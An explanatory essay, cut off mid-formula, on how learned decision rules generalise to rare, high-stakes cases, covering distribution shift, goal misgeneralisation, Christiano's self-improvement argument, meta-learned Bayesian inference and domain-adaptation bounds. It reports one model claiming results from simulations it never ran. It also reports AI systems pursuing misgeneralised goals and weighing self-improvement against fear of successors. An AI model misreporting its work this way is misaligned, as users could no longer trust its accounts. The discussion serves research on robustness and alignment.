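# How well decision rules learned by machines carry over to rare, high-stakes situations

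## What is being asked when a trained system meets a new, high-stakes decision?

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing out the rules. A developer supplies many examples of a task and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the software's internal numbers until it scores well. These systems forecast the weather, play board games, read medical scans and answer questions in plain language. They do many such tasks at least as well as skilled people.

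That record comes mostly from situations common enough to practise on. Some decisions are rare and resemble few of the examples the system learned from. Some of these are also high-stakes, meaning a single error causes large, often irreparable harm. It is an open question whether what a system learned from common cases still works in these cases.

### Who goes to hospital?

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues reused one of the project's datasets in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The dataset covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died, and records 46 facts about each, such as age, heart rate, blood test results and chest X-ray findings.

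The *objective* is the quantity that training pushes a system to lower (a loss) or raise (a reward). For the pneumonia system, a natural loss is the gap between the predicted chance of death and what happened to the patient, averaged over everyone in the training data.

To decide which patients to admit, a system needs a *policy* as well as a prediction. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, such as "admit anyone whose predicted risk is above 5 per cent".

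The *training distribution* is the range of situations a system was trained on and how often each occurred. Here it was 9,847 adults, most aged between 60 and 90; the researchers held back the other patients for testing. Standard machine learning theory assumes that the cases a system meets in use come from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, calls this assumption a "contract", and its first example of a breach is a medical model moved to another hospital. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. A situation is *out of distribution* if training covered it hardly or not at all.

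A *learned heuristic* is a decision rule that a system acquired through training rather than from a programmer. One method in the 1990s project produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In the data, asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. Using the rule to decide whom to admit would be dangerous, because it would send home patients who need intensive care.

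The asthma rule lowered the loss, and it would have passed the test on the held-back patients too, since asthmatics among them had received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which store what they learn in numbers that nobody could interpret. On one dataset, they had a 0.86 chance of ranking a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum of risk factors. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule. They could have repaired that rule, but they had no way to find out what else was wrong with the networks, so they chose logistic regression.

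### How new is a new case?

Every patient is new in some sense. The least new are those of a familiar kind, such as a 72-year-old with a fever and a cloudy X-ray who resembles hundreds of patients in the records but matches none exactly. Ordinary testing on held-back data measures performance on such patients well.

Trained systems have more trouble with new combinations of familiar features. In an interview with the medical journal NCMJ, Caruana described a 105-year-old with a history of asthma and heart disease who arrives with a blocked airway. Few doctors would rate this patient as low risk, but a model trained on hospital records would, because earlier patients with any one of these warning signs received prompt, excellent care.

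A new case may also have a value at the edge of the data or past it, in what statisticians call the tail. In the reanalysis by Caruana and colleagues, predicted risk climbs steeply from age 66 to 90, levels off, and then drops above 100. They doubt that the drop is real, because the data contain very few patients over 95 and the error bars there are wide enough to fit a flat line.

The deepest kind of novelty is a new mechanism, where the relationship between the observations and the outcome has changed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives COVID-19 as an example. The disease had no diagnosis code until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A pneumonia model in use that winter would have received those patients as pneumonia patients, with nothing in its input to distinguish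 them.

Statisticians write the observations as X and the outcome as Y, and separate a change in P(X), the mix of cases, from a change in P(Y|X), the outcome to expect for a given case. An older population changes P(X), while a revised treatment changes P(Y|X). The remedies differ, as Butler and colleagues show with an invented example in which a model for predicting sepsis fails at a second hospital. Its developers retrain it with extra weight on the patients most like those at the second hospital. This barely helps, because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, and the developers should have recalibrated the measurements instead.

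How unusual the inputs look is therefore a poor guide to how badly a model will do. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges between ecosystems and the air, measures change in the inputs separately from change in the relationship between inputs and outcome. The inputs differ from the training data least for later dates, more for new places, and most for unfamiliar temperatures. Changes in the relationship follow a different order, and for one of the predicted quantities the relationship changes less for new places than for later dates.

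Systems that act over many steps can meet novelty at more points. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list five: the situation the system starts from, what it can observe, how its chosen actions are carried out, how the world responds, and how the reward is computed. In the benchmarks and small experiments they examined, no method performed best under every kind of change. Calling a system "robust" without specifying the kind of change therefore tells readers little.

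Rarity and high stakes are both distinct from novelty, though they often accompany it. In the pneumonia data, no patient has a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120 beats a minute, apparently because staff entered every normal rate (about 60 to 100 for an adult) as zero. If a hospital entered the actual rate, the input would be new to the model even though the patient was ordinary. Stakes can also be high in common cases. Hospitals see pneumonia every day, and about one patient in nine in the dataset died.

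Rarity, high stakes and novelty often occur together. Rare cases leave few examples, so they are more likely to be new to the system. High stakes also reduce the number of examples, because people step in. Doctors did not leave asthmatics with pneumonia untreated to see what would happen, and usually could not ethically have done so. The records therefore don't show how these patients would have fared without treatment, which is what the admission decision depends on.

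### Three ways to get a decision wrong

Deciding under uncertainty involves judging what is likely and weighing how bad each possible mistake would be. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply this old distinction to emergency triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. They express the weighing as a single number, the *cost ratio*, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is judged to be than an unnecessary referral.

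The ratio fixes how likely an emergency must be before the system should act. Suppose the chance of an emergency is p and the cost ratio is r. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of p × r. Sending the patient to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − p, since the trip is wasted only if there was no emergency. Hospital is the better choice when p × r is larger than 1 − p, which works out as

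p > 1 / (1 + r).

The threshold is 50 per cent at a ratio of 1 and about 9 per cent at a ratio of 10. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 15 per cent chance of an emergency can therefore disagree about what to do without either having made a medical error.

Both parts serve a goal, which is the outcome the system is steering towards. Formal decision theory represents the goal and the weighing in the same utility function, the scale on which an agent ranks outcomes. They are still worth separating, because a wrong cost ratio is an error of degree that a better number can correct, while a system with the wrong goal applies its competence to achieving something else.

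A system that sends home an asthmatic patient whose real chance of an emergency is 15 per cent may have gone wrong in one of three ways. It may have estimated the chance at 3 per cent because of the asthma rule. It may have estimated the chance correctly but misweighed the consequences, counting a wasted bed as heavily as a missed emergency. Or it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it trained at a hospital where doctors admitted everyone who needed a bed, "admit those who need care" and "admit those whom the doctors would admit" would fit its training equally well. If it learned the second goal, it will work as intended until it is used at a hospital where doctors turn away patients who cannot pay. Researchers use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a system competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

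The three failures look the same from the outside. Yamin and colleagues point out that a test that records only a model's default behavior cannot distinguish the first two, even though poor diagnosis calls for better medical inference and poor priorities call for explicit instructions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) draws a related distinction between accidents in which the designer wrote down the wrong objective and accidents in which the objective was right but the system's beliefs were bad. It adds that a system far from its training data may be both wrong and highly confident, so that nothing prompts a person to check.

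### Christiano's argument about momentous choices

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued that a system with none of these faults would not need special preparation for the gravest decisions. He made the argument in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, an essay from 2014 or earlier hosted on the website Arbital. The essay concerns whether an artificial agent should build its own successor, which is about as large a decision as such an agent could face.

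The essay responds to a concern of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the mathematical foundations of AI safety. An agent that improves itself, or builds a better version, needs some reason to trust that the new version will keep the old one's goals. Formal proof would be the strongest reason, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem limits what the agent can prove. A consistent formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove, so it cannot prove in general that its own reasoning is sound, or that the reasoning of a similar successor is. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that the agent cannot rely on prediction instead, because an agent able to foresee a smarter successor's every action would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI's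 Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that, with stakes this high, even extensive testing and an intuition that the system will keep working are not enough without a formal understanding of why it should.

Christiano's reply assumes an agent A that shares our values, represented by a utility function U. It also assumes that A's estimate of the expected value of any quantity, empirical or mathematical, is as good as ours. When A considers an outcome that includes a new agent, B, the expected value of U given that B exists is one more quantity to estimate. A's estimate will not be predictably too high or too low, so A will give B's existence the right weight when it chooses. U accounts for the stakes of the decision as it does for any other consequence, so A needs no separate theory of self-improvement.

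The claim depends heavily on the word "predictably". A may well be wrong about B, but the premises rule out an error that we could have foreseen, since our estimate would then have been better than A's. The claim is only that A's judgement is on a par with human judgement, and people have no record of building successors smarter than themselves either.

Christiano also considers the objection that an agent might be too careless when the required confidence is very high. He answers that the agent will strike the right balance between reliability and speed "by construction" if it shares our values and its beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. He adds that the chain of risky steps may be short. Ten successive improvements of 30 per cent each amount to a more than thirteenfold increase, and each version can watch the next one at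 work.

The argument rests on three premises: shared values, estimates at least as good as a person's, and calibration on this kind of case. The last is easy to overlook because a system could be well calibrated across a million everyday forecasts and badly wrong about the ten that concern successors, with almost no effect on its average calibration.

In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* (2014), Benya Fallenstein of MIRI accepted that the plan had a good chance of working for a limited run of improvements, given an agent that met the premises and had a design its makers understood. But Fallenstein questioned whether anyone could justifiably believe they had an agent that really pursued the goals its makers gave it and would reason well about surprising problems they had never tested. Nobody can run a hundred episodes of runaway self-improvement and count how many went well. Some kinds of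 bad reasoning might also be too rare to turn up in testing, or might appear only when a smarter successor prompted them. People do cope with strange surroundings, but Fallenstein suspected that natural selection had bred this robustness into them and that intelligence alone might not supply it.

Christiano replied in the comments that making good predictions about the world already includes making them in such cases. He granted that a system might predict well in some contexts and badly in others, and that this could be especially harmful here, but he thought it was not especially likely and that the usual techniques could prevent it. The disagreement is largely about how much a system's competence varies between contexts, which is more an empirical question than a logical one.

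Recent work offers some support for both sides. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable successors and would probably hold back. Salib also grants that some systems might be able to improve themselves but unable to see the danger, which is the uneven competence Fallenstein feared. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"* reports that training language models to state their confidence cut calibration error by up to 90 per cent, with gains on both the training tasks and new ones. Calibration can therefore carry over to new test questions, but building a successor is much less like the tasks the models trained on.

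Christiano's conclusion follows if the premises hold, and Fallenstein largely conceded this. The evidence from games, weather forecasting, medicine, simulated war and AI alignment bears on the separate question of whether training makes the premises true.

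## How does training on many examples produce good decisions under uncertainty?

Christiano's argument starts from an agent whose estimates are already as good as a person's. Training can produce such estimates without anyone programming the rules of probability, because of how a system gets a good score when cases that look the same turn out differently.

### What different losses teach

Suppose a hospital wants a system to predict how long its pneumonia patients will stay. Among patients with similar records, nine in ten go home after 2 days and one in ten stays for 30. The records don't show which patients will stay longer, so the system has to give the same answer for all of them. The answer that scores best depends on the loss function.

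A common loss for numerical predictions is squared error, the square of the gap between prediction and outcome. For any prediction c,

average squared error = variance of the outcomes + (c − mean)².

The system cannot control the variance, so its best prediction is the mean, 4.8 days. Statisticians call this the conditional mean because it is the average outcome given what the system observed. It matches no actual patient's outcome, and the same averaging tends to make forecasts of extreme events less extreme.

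Log loss works on probabilities instead. The system states a probability for each possible outcome, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a fraction p of these patients have a long stay and the system states q, its average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q equals p. A system that minimises log loss will therefore state a 10 per cent chance of a long stay, which is the calibrated answer. Language models learn to predict the next word in this way.

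Neither loss accounts for how harmful a mistake is. To decide whether a 10 per cent chance justifies keeping a bed free, the hospital still needs to know how harmful it is to lack a bed when a patient needs one, relative to keeping one empty unnecessarily.

Both results hold separately for every group of similar patients, however small, but only if training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training stops short of that. A group that makes up one patient in a million contributes about a millionth of the average loss, so training does very little to correct the system's errors on that group.

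### From many problems to Bayes' rule

Evidence often arrives a piece at a time. The standard way to handle this is Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation (the prior). Each new observation shifts probability towards the explanations that made it likely, producing the posterior. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains how a neural network can learn this procedure from examples alone. The method is called meta-learning because practice on many problems teaches the network how to learn within a new one.

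Their simplest example uses coins. A computer picks a coin at random, with every degree of bias equally likely, and tosses it several times. Before each toss, the network predicts the chance of heads from the tosses so far, without being told the coin's bias. Training lowers the log loss of these predictions, and then the computer picks another coin.

Consider all the training sequences that begin heads, heads, tails, heads. Coins that favour heads produce this opening more often than coins that favour tails, so they make up more of these sequences. To minimise its loss, the network has to match the share of these sequences in which heads comes next. That share is an average over all the coins, each weighted by its probability given the four tosses:

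P(next toss | history) = sum over coins of P(coin | history) × P(next toss | coin).

This is exactly the Bayesian prediction. For these coins, it is (h + 1) / (n + 2) after h heads in n tosses, or two-thirds after three heads in four tosses. The trained network makes this prediction without further changes to its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted. Its memory only has to hold a summary of the tosses, such as h and n.

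The training distribution supplies the prior, so an explanation that was rare in training starts with a low probability. If the true explanation had probability P in training, the Bayesian predictor's total loss over a whole sequence is at most log₂(1/P) bits more than that of a predictor who knew the explanation from the start. One bit is the loss from predicting a single fair coin toss. The bound is about 10 bits for a one-in-a-thousand explanation and 20 bits for a one-in-a-million one. An ideal learner can therefore recover from a rare surprise fairly quickly, but it may have to decide before it has seen enough evidence. If training never included the explanation, the bound guarantees nothing.

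Ortega and colleagues' result assumes that the true source of the data is among those the network trained on, that the mix of problems stays fixed, and that training finds the minimum, which they called a very strong assumption. They also warned that minimising the average loss ignores how widely the losses vary, so the resulting strategies are risk-neutral, and brittle if the training problems don't represent the world accurately. As one remedy, they proposed changing how often each problem appears in training according to how well the strategy does on it.

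Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, then tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). They trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks for which they could calculate the ideal strategy. In the gambling tasks, the network repeatedly chose between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it had to balance exploring both against using the one that seemed better. The trained networks' choices and predictions were almost indistinguishable from those of the ideal strategy, and separate training runs converged on the same behaviour.

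Later work extended the result to harder problems. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) found that several kinds of network could closely approximate the ideal predictor even when the source of the data changed without warning. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) used problems too numerous to memorise. In one task, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) had to work out a secret code that paired 20 symbols with 20 others. There are about 2.4 billion billion such codes, and training never repeated one. The network's uncertainty was within 0.003 bits of the exact value on average.

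Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether this skill extends beyond the training conditions. They trained a transformer to track a hidden state through 20 noisy observations, then tested it on 50. Its average error rose smoothly from less than 0.0001 bits to about 0.03 bits. They also trained a variant whose top two layers lacked attention, the mechanism that retrieves information from earlier inputs. Its error was 0.002 bits at 20 observations but 1.8 bits at 50. Both networks would have appeared highly accurate in a test that used only the training length.

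*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) shows how varied training needs to be for one class of problem, which resembles estimating many drivers' true accident rates from their numbers of claims. The paper measures *regret*, meaning how much worse a policy does than the best available policy, which here is an estimator that knows how accident rates vary among drivers. It proves that when an ideal learner is trained on randomly generated patterns of variation, its regret shrinks towards zero as the number of drivers grows, at close to the fastest possible rate. This holds for every pattern within a fixed range of rates, but the proof doesn't cover rates above that range. Training doesn't need to include the exact pattern that turns up in use, but it must give enough probability to patterns close to it.

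### A key, a hammer and a locked chest

An ideal learner knows when to stop trusting a rule that usually works. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) built a small text game to study how training affects this judgement in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. In the game, an obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the exit from a room, and the player has two tools nearby, such as a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80 per cent of the time and the hammer does nothing. But sometimes the lock has changed, and only the hammer works. Every failed attempt produces the same message, "nothing", so a single failure could be bad luck or a changed lock.

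Let v be the proportion of locks that have changed. A changed lock always defeats the key, while a normal lock defeats it k times in a row with probability 0.2^k. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

v / (v + (1 − v) × 0.2^k).

If v is 5 per cent, the posterior probability π rises to 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π passes about 44 per cent, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

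Small language models were trained from scratch on 9 million games each. A scripted player produced the games, switching tools with a probability equal to the posterior. After two failures, for example, it picked up the hammer 57 per cent of the time, although always picking it up at that point would have won more games. The trained models divided their choices in almost the same way, giving the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. They also switched sooner for obstacles whose rules changed more often.

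The match is close, but the models only had to reproduce how often the scripted player switched, because that player had already done the Bayesian calculation. Models that had seen a rule in just 900 games also responded less to each new failure than they should have.

The researchers then applied *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes its own attempts and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn a reward. A model earned a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit. After one failure, when the key is still the better bet, training reduced the hammer's share of choices from 22 to 10 per cent. After two failures, training raised it from 56 to 77 per cent, even though the key usually works and most rewarded games were therefore ones in which the model had used it. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the original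 models and the best possible policy.

The models' choices no longer matched the probabilities, because the reward depended on winning and not on calibration. That is fine as long as the payoffs stay the same. But if using the hammer began to damage whatever was in the chest, the right threshold would go up, while the trained policy would still switch at the old one. The policy would then weigh the consequences wrongly, even if the network's estimate of the lock's state were still correct.

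### When the right action is rare

In these first experiments, the hammer appeared in the training games often enough for the models to try it. The researchers next made early switching rare by taking most games from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times, when it was too late for switching to matter. Across seven levels of rarity, the hammer's share of decisions after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 to 1 in 23,000. The researchers ran reinforcement learning 30 times at each level, with up to 102,400 attempts per run.

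Most runs learned to switch when the hammer appeared most often, but none of the 90 runs did when it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Training instead reduced the small probability that the models had originally given to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The key kept winning games, so its share of the probability kept growing, while the models almost never tried the hammer and so were almost never rewarded for it.

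The training algorithm explains where the boundary lies. It has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is no difference to learn from. A group teaches the model to switch only if at least one attempt uses the hammer in time and wins. If a single attempt has probability q of doing this, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability

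1 − (1 − q)^N.

Adding this up over all the groups gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before training. A run had even odds of learning to switch when this number was about 35. Roughly one run in ten succeeded when it was 10, and nine in ten when it was 80.

This count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. With groups of 256, the budget covers only 400 problems. If 5 per cent of locks have changed, about 20 of those problems require the hammer, so there can be only about 20 successful groups, however many attempts each contains. Under these conditions, one of ten runs learned to switch. When the researchers presented the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned to switch.

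More training also worked in cases that had looked hopeless. At the 1-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch with four or eight times the original budget, almost exactly the number predicted from the count of successful groups. For a switch ten times rarer, the researchers estimated that a run would need about 40 times the budget to have an even chance of learning it. They repeated key tests with different learning rates, optimisers and model sizes. With some changes, a run needed up to two or three times as many successful groups, but their count remained a better predictor than the number of attempts or of distinct problems.

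Runs that learned to switch tools usually learned to do so for every obstacle. The game had nine test rules, each pairing a different obstacle with its usual tool. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the rules, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points.

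Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that this happens because all the rules share one pattern, where the usual tool fails and the other one works. The original models learned that pattern from all the obstacles together, so success with any one would strengthen the same internal mechanism. The researchers haven't looked inside the networks to check. If they are right, a system can learn the correct response to a rare emergency from more common problems with the same structure. But every rule in the game had the same structure, so the experiment doesn't show that the skill would carry over to a new kind of problem.

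More practice is also a much easier remedy in a game. A run expected to produce 35 successful groups may include thousands of failed attempts, none of which does any harm. A hospital can't collect experience of a rare emergency this way. It would need a simulation that represents the emergency accurately.

### Why good learners use simple rules

A system trained towards the Bayesian answer may end up with a very simple rule if its training problems favour one. Psychologists have long debated whether people weigh all the available evidence or rely on shortcuts. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking a language model, Claude 2, to invent thousands of realistic problems. They then trained separate networks on those problems and compared the networks' behaviour with people's.

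In the decision-making problems, a network was given two options described by several attributes and had to choose the one with the higher score on a hidden measure. The researchers prepared three sets of about 7,000 problems. They measured how unequally the network weighted the attributes on a scale where 0 means equal weights and higher values mean that a few attributes dominate. When the attributes came in order of importance, the network relied mainly on one of them (0.34). When all the attributes pointed in the same direction, it gave them roughly equal weight (0.07). When neither was the case, it used a weighted combination (0.18).

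People in an earlier experiment had used the same three strategies under matching conditions. Networks trained on problems from hand-written formulas did too, which suggests that the strategies come from the structure of the problems rather than a quirk of the language model. In two further experiments, the networks trained on invented problems predicted people's individual choices better than rival models.

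So a one-reason rule can be close to the best policy for the problems a learner has trained on. It can also fail badly when the problems change, because a network that could always decide correctly from the first attribute has not been trained for cases where that attribute is misleading. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data was this kind of heuristic.

Jagadish and colleagues found a similar weakness in a task that involved predicting one quantity from another. About three-quarters of the invented relationships were straight lines, and most of these sloped upwards and passed close to zero. The trained network predicted less accurately outside the range of its examples, where it relied on its prior. Its guesses there were too low, as people's tend to be.

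### Beyond small, artificial worlds

In all these experiments, the researchers chose problems simple enough for them to calculate or specify the right answer. That makes the comparisons precise but leaves open how far the results apply elsewhere. Mikulik and colleagues pointed out that on complex tasks, a network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, or training may fail to find it. The chest game has a vocabulary of 108 words and only one kind of conflict between habit and evidence. The largest model in that experiment had 85 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than commercial language models have. The researchers who designed the game say the figure of 35 is specific to it and to their training method.

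The researchers also took a first look at a larger model, OLMo-3-7B, whose habits come from ordinary text. After one failure, it switched tools 95 per cent of the time when its prior expectation was weak and 74 per cent when it was strong, as the small models' results would suggest. But it often replied with invalid moves and won only 60 per cent of ordinary games, so they couldn't test whether reinforcement learning would teach it a rare action.

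Other studies of larger models show how much the training signal matters. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined models that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. After each of five rounds, the model learns which of three flights the user wanted. A version trained on the user's true choices agreed with the ideal Bayesian recommendation 69 per cent of the time. A version trained on the recommendations of a Bayesian program, which were sometimes wrong about the user, agreed 84 per cent of the time. The original model did little better than chance.

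Training on the user's true choices should have been enough with unlimited data, by the same argument as for the coins. But when data is limited, these choices are noisier examples, probably because the user's choice in an early round depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed. The Bayesian program's recommendation depends only on the evidence so far, so the model can learn from it how to make a good guess at that point.

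General-purpose models can also do much better when they can reason in writing before answering. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked several models to identify invented proteins from a series of measurements. When the models had to answer immediately, their final probability for the right protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter's. When they could reason in writing first, their answers on the simpler version of the task were almost exact.

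A harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, correctly identified this, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had never run. With the ability to run code, it matched the ideal experimenter. In both versions, however, the prompt gave the model the prior and the exact probabilities behind every measurement, which someone facing a real and unfamiliar decision would have to work out first.

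## What can theory guarantee when a situation differs from the training examples?

The exact results for coins and locked chests apply to learners that meet the same mix of problems in use as in training. Statistical learning theory offers a more general guarantee, called a *generalisation bound*, which is an upper limit on how often a trained system will err on cases it hasn't seen. A developer can compute one without knowing how the data arose, but the new cases must still come from the training distribution. Later theorems show how much of the guarantee still holds when they don't.

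### What a generalisation bound promises

The simplest bound covers a developer who looks at m training examples and then picks one decision rule, h, from a fixed list of N candidates. If the examples are independent draws from the training distribution, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error of h ≤ training error of h + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The true error is the chance that h is wrong on a new example drawn from the same distribution, and δ is the risk that the training sample was misleading. The last term is a safety margin. It shrinks as the number of training examples increases, and it grows with N because trying more rules makes it more likely that one will fit the sample by luck.

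Suppose each candidate rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, so there are 2^1000 rules, and δ is 1 per cent. With the 9,847 training patients in the pneumonia data, the margin is about 19 percentage points. With a million patients, it is just under 2 points.

The same formula is useless for a large neural network. If a network has 85 million parameters of 16 bits each and trains on 9 million examples, the margin is about 7, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that classical bounds are usually vacuous for deep networks, mainly because the networks have so many parameters. Modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, according to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025).

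Newer bounds avoid the problem by counting individual words as examples or by considering only rules with a short description. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses the second approach for language models that grade the output of other models. Its guarantees are tight enough to be useful, but each holds for only one combination of graded model, settings and mix of prompts. If any of these changes, the developer must recompute the guarantee using a labelled sample of the new cases.

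One of the datasets in that paper consists entirely of jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. So a bound can cover strange and hostile inputs, as long as someone can collect enough of them and label them correctly.

### When the new cases come from somewhere else

Often a developer has plenty of labelled examples from one place and wants to use the system in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learned from one group of people's email and now has to work for a new user. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the new one the target, T. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound for any rule h is

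error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The distance d compares the source and target distributions using only the rules the learner could have chosen. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases, and d is twice the largest gap between those fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any one of these rules achieves.

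The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. When h errs on a target case, either h* errs too or the two rules disagree, so the error of h on the target is at most the error of h* plus their rate of disagreement there. That rate is at most ½ d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source, where they disagree only if at least one of them errs. Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, a filter with 5 per cent error on the source, a ½ d of 10 points and a λ of 4 points will err on at most 19 per cent of the new user's email.

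A developer can estimate d without knowing the right answers for the target. One way is to train a second classifier to tell whether a case came from the training distribution or the target. If it can't, the two distributions are close together. Estimating λ is harder because it requires correct labels from the target. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as a precondition for success. λ is large when the relationship between observations and outcome has changed so much that no single rule works on both distributions. For example, if one hospital sends asthmatic patients to intensive care and another doesn't, there may be no single rule that predicts deaths accurately at both.

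For a truly new case, neither d nor λ can be estimated in advance, because d requires a sample of target cases and λ requires their labels. Treating the case as a distribution of its own doesn't help. If the learner could have chosen either of two rules that agree on almost everything in training but disagree on this case, half of d is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. Flexible systems such as neural networks nearly always allow such a pair.

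A better algorithm cannot avoid this. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that a learner with labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases needs both d and λ to be small, even if the correct answer for any given input never changes.

In one of their examples, the source consists of evenly spaced points on a line, all labeled 0, and the target consists of points in the gaps between them, all labeled 1. The learner's rules can only divide the line at a cut-off, so they can barely distinguish the two sets of points, and d is tiny. Yet the best rule for the source is wrong about nearly every target point. The learner would have received the same data if the target labels had all been 0, so whatever it does, it must fail badly under one of the two labelings. The theorems show more generally that for any algorithm, there is a target on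 which it has at least an even chance of getting half or more of the cases wrong.

The same paper also tests the remedy from the sepsis example, reweighting the training cases to resemble the target. Suppose a system can only use rules that predict recovery below a cut-off age and death above it. In the training records, everyone recovered except patients between the 70th and 90th percentiles of age. The best cut-off is the 70th percentile, which misclassifies only the oldest tenth. The system is then used in a hospital that admits only patients in that age range. If they recover, as in the training records, the original rule is wrong about all of them and reweighting corrects every error. If they die, the original rule is right about all of them and reweighting makes every prediction wrong. The training records and the new patients' ages are the same in both cases, so the developer can't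 tell from them whether reweighting will help or harm.

### One case in 100,000

Even when new cases come from the training distribution, a low average error can hide disastrous errors on rare cases. Suppose a system always gets one kind of case wrong, and that kind makes up one case in 100,000. These mistakes add only 0.00001 to its average error. The safety margin for a million patients was almost 2,000 times larger than that. By the same formula, a developer would need about 3.5 trillion examples to reduce the margin to 0.00001.

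Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and an error on the special kind of case has a loss of 10,000. The same mistakes then add 0.00001 × 10,000, or 0.1, to the average loss.

This can reverse a comparison between two systems. Suppose system A errs on 5 per cent of ordinary cases and never on the special kind, while system B errs on 4 per cent of ordinary cases and always on the special kind. Someone who compares only error rates will choose B, because its average error is 4 per cent against A's 5. But B's average loss is 0.14, nearly three times A's 0.05.

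The usual remedy is to weight the loss on each training example by how serious an error on it would be. Examples of the special kind then carry about 9 per cent of the total weight instead of 0.001 per cent, so correcting errors on them noticeably lowers the total loss.

To weight high-stakes examples more heavily, someone has to recognise them before training starts and know roughly how much worse errors on them are, and that information may not exist. Weighting also cannot help if the data contain no such examples. If they occur once in 100,000 cases, a random sample of 100,000 has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. If it contains one, a large network may simply memorise it.

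The guarantee also weakens because the margin in the simple bound is proportional to the largest possible loss. Allowing for errors with a loss of 10,000 raises the margin for a million patients from about 0.02 to about 190, which is too wide to be useful when the average loss is 0.1. Sharper bounds exist, but they can't change the fact that the average loss depends on a handful of cases.

Weighting changes the meaning of a system's output, too. If training counts missed emergencies r times as heavily as unnecessary referrals, log loss is lowest when the system states

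q = r × p / (r × p + 1 − p)

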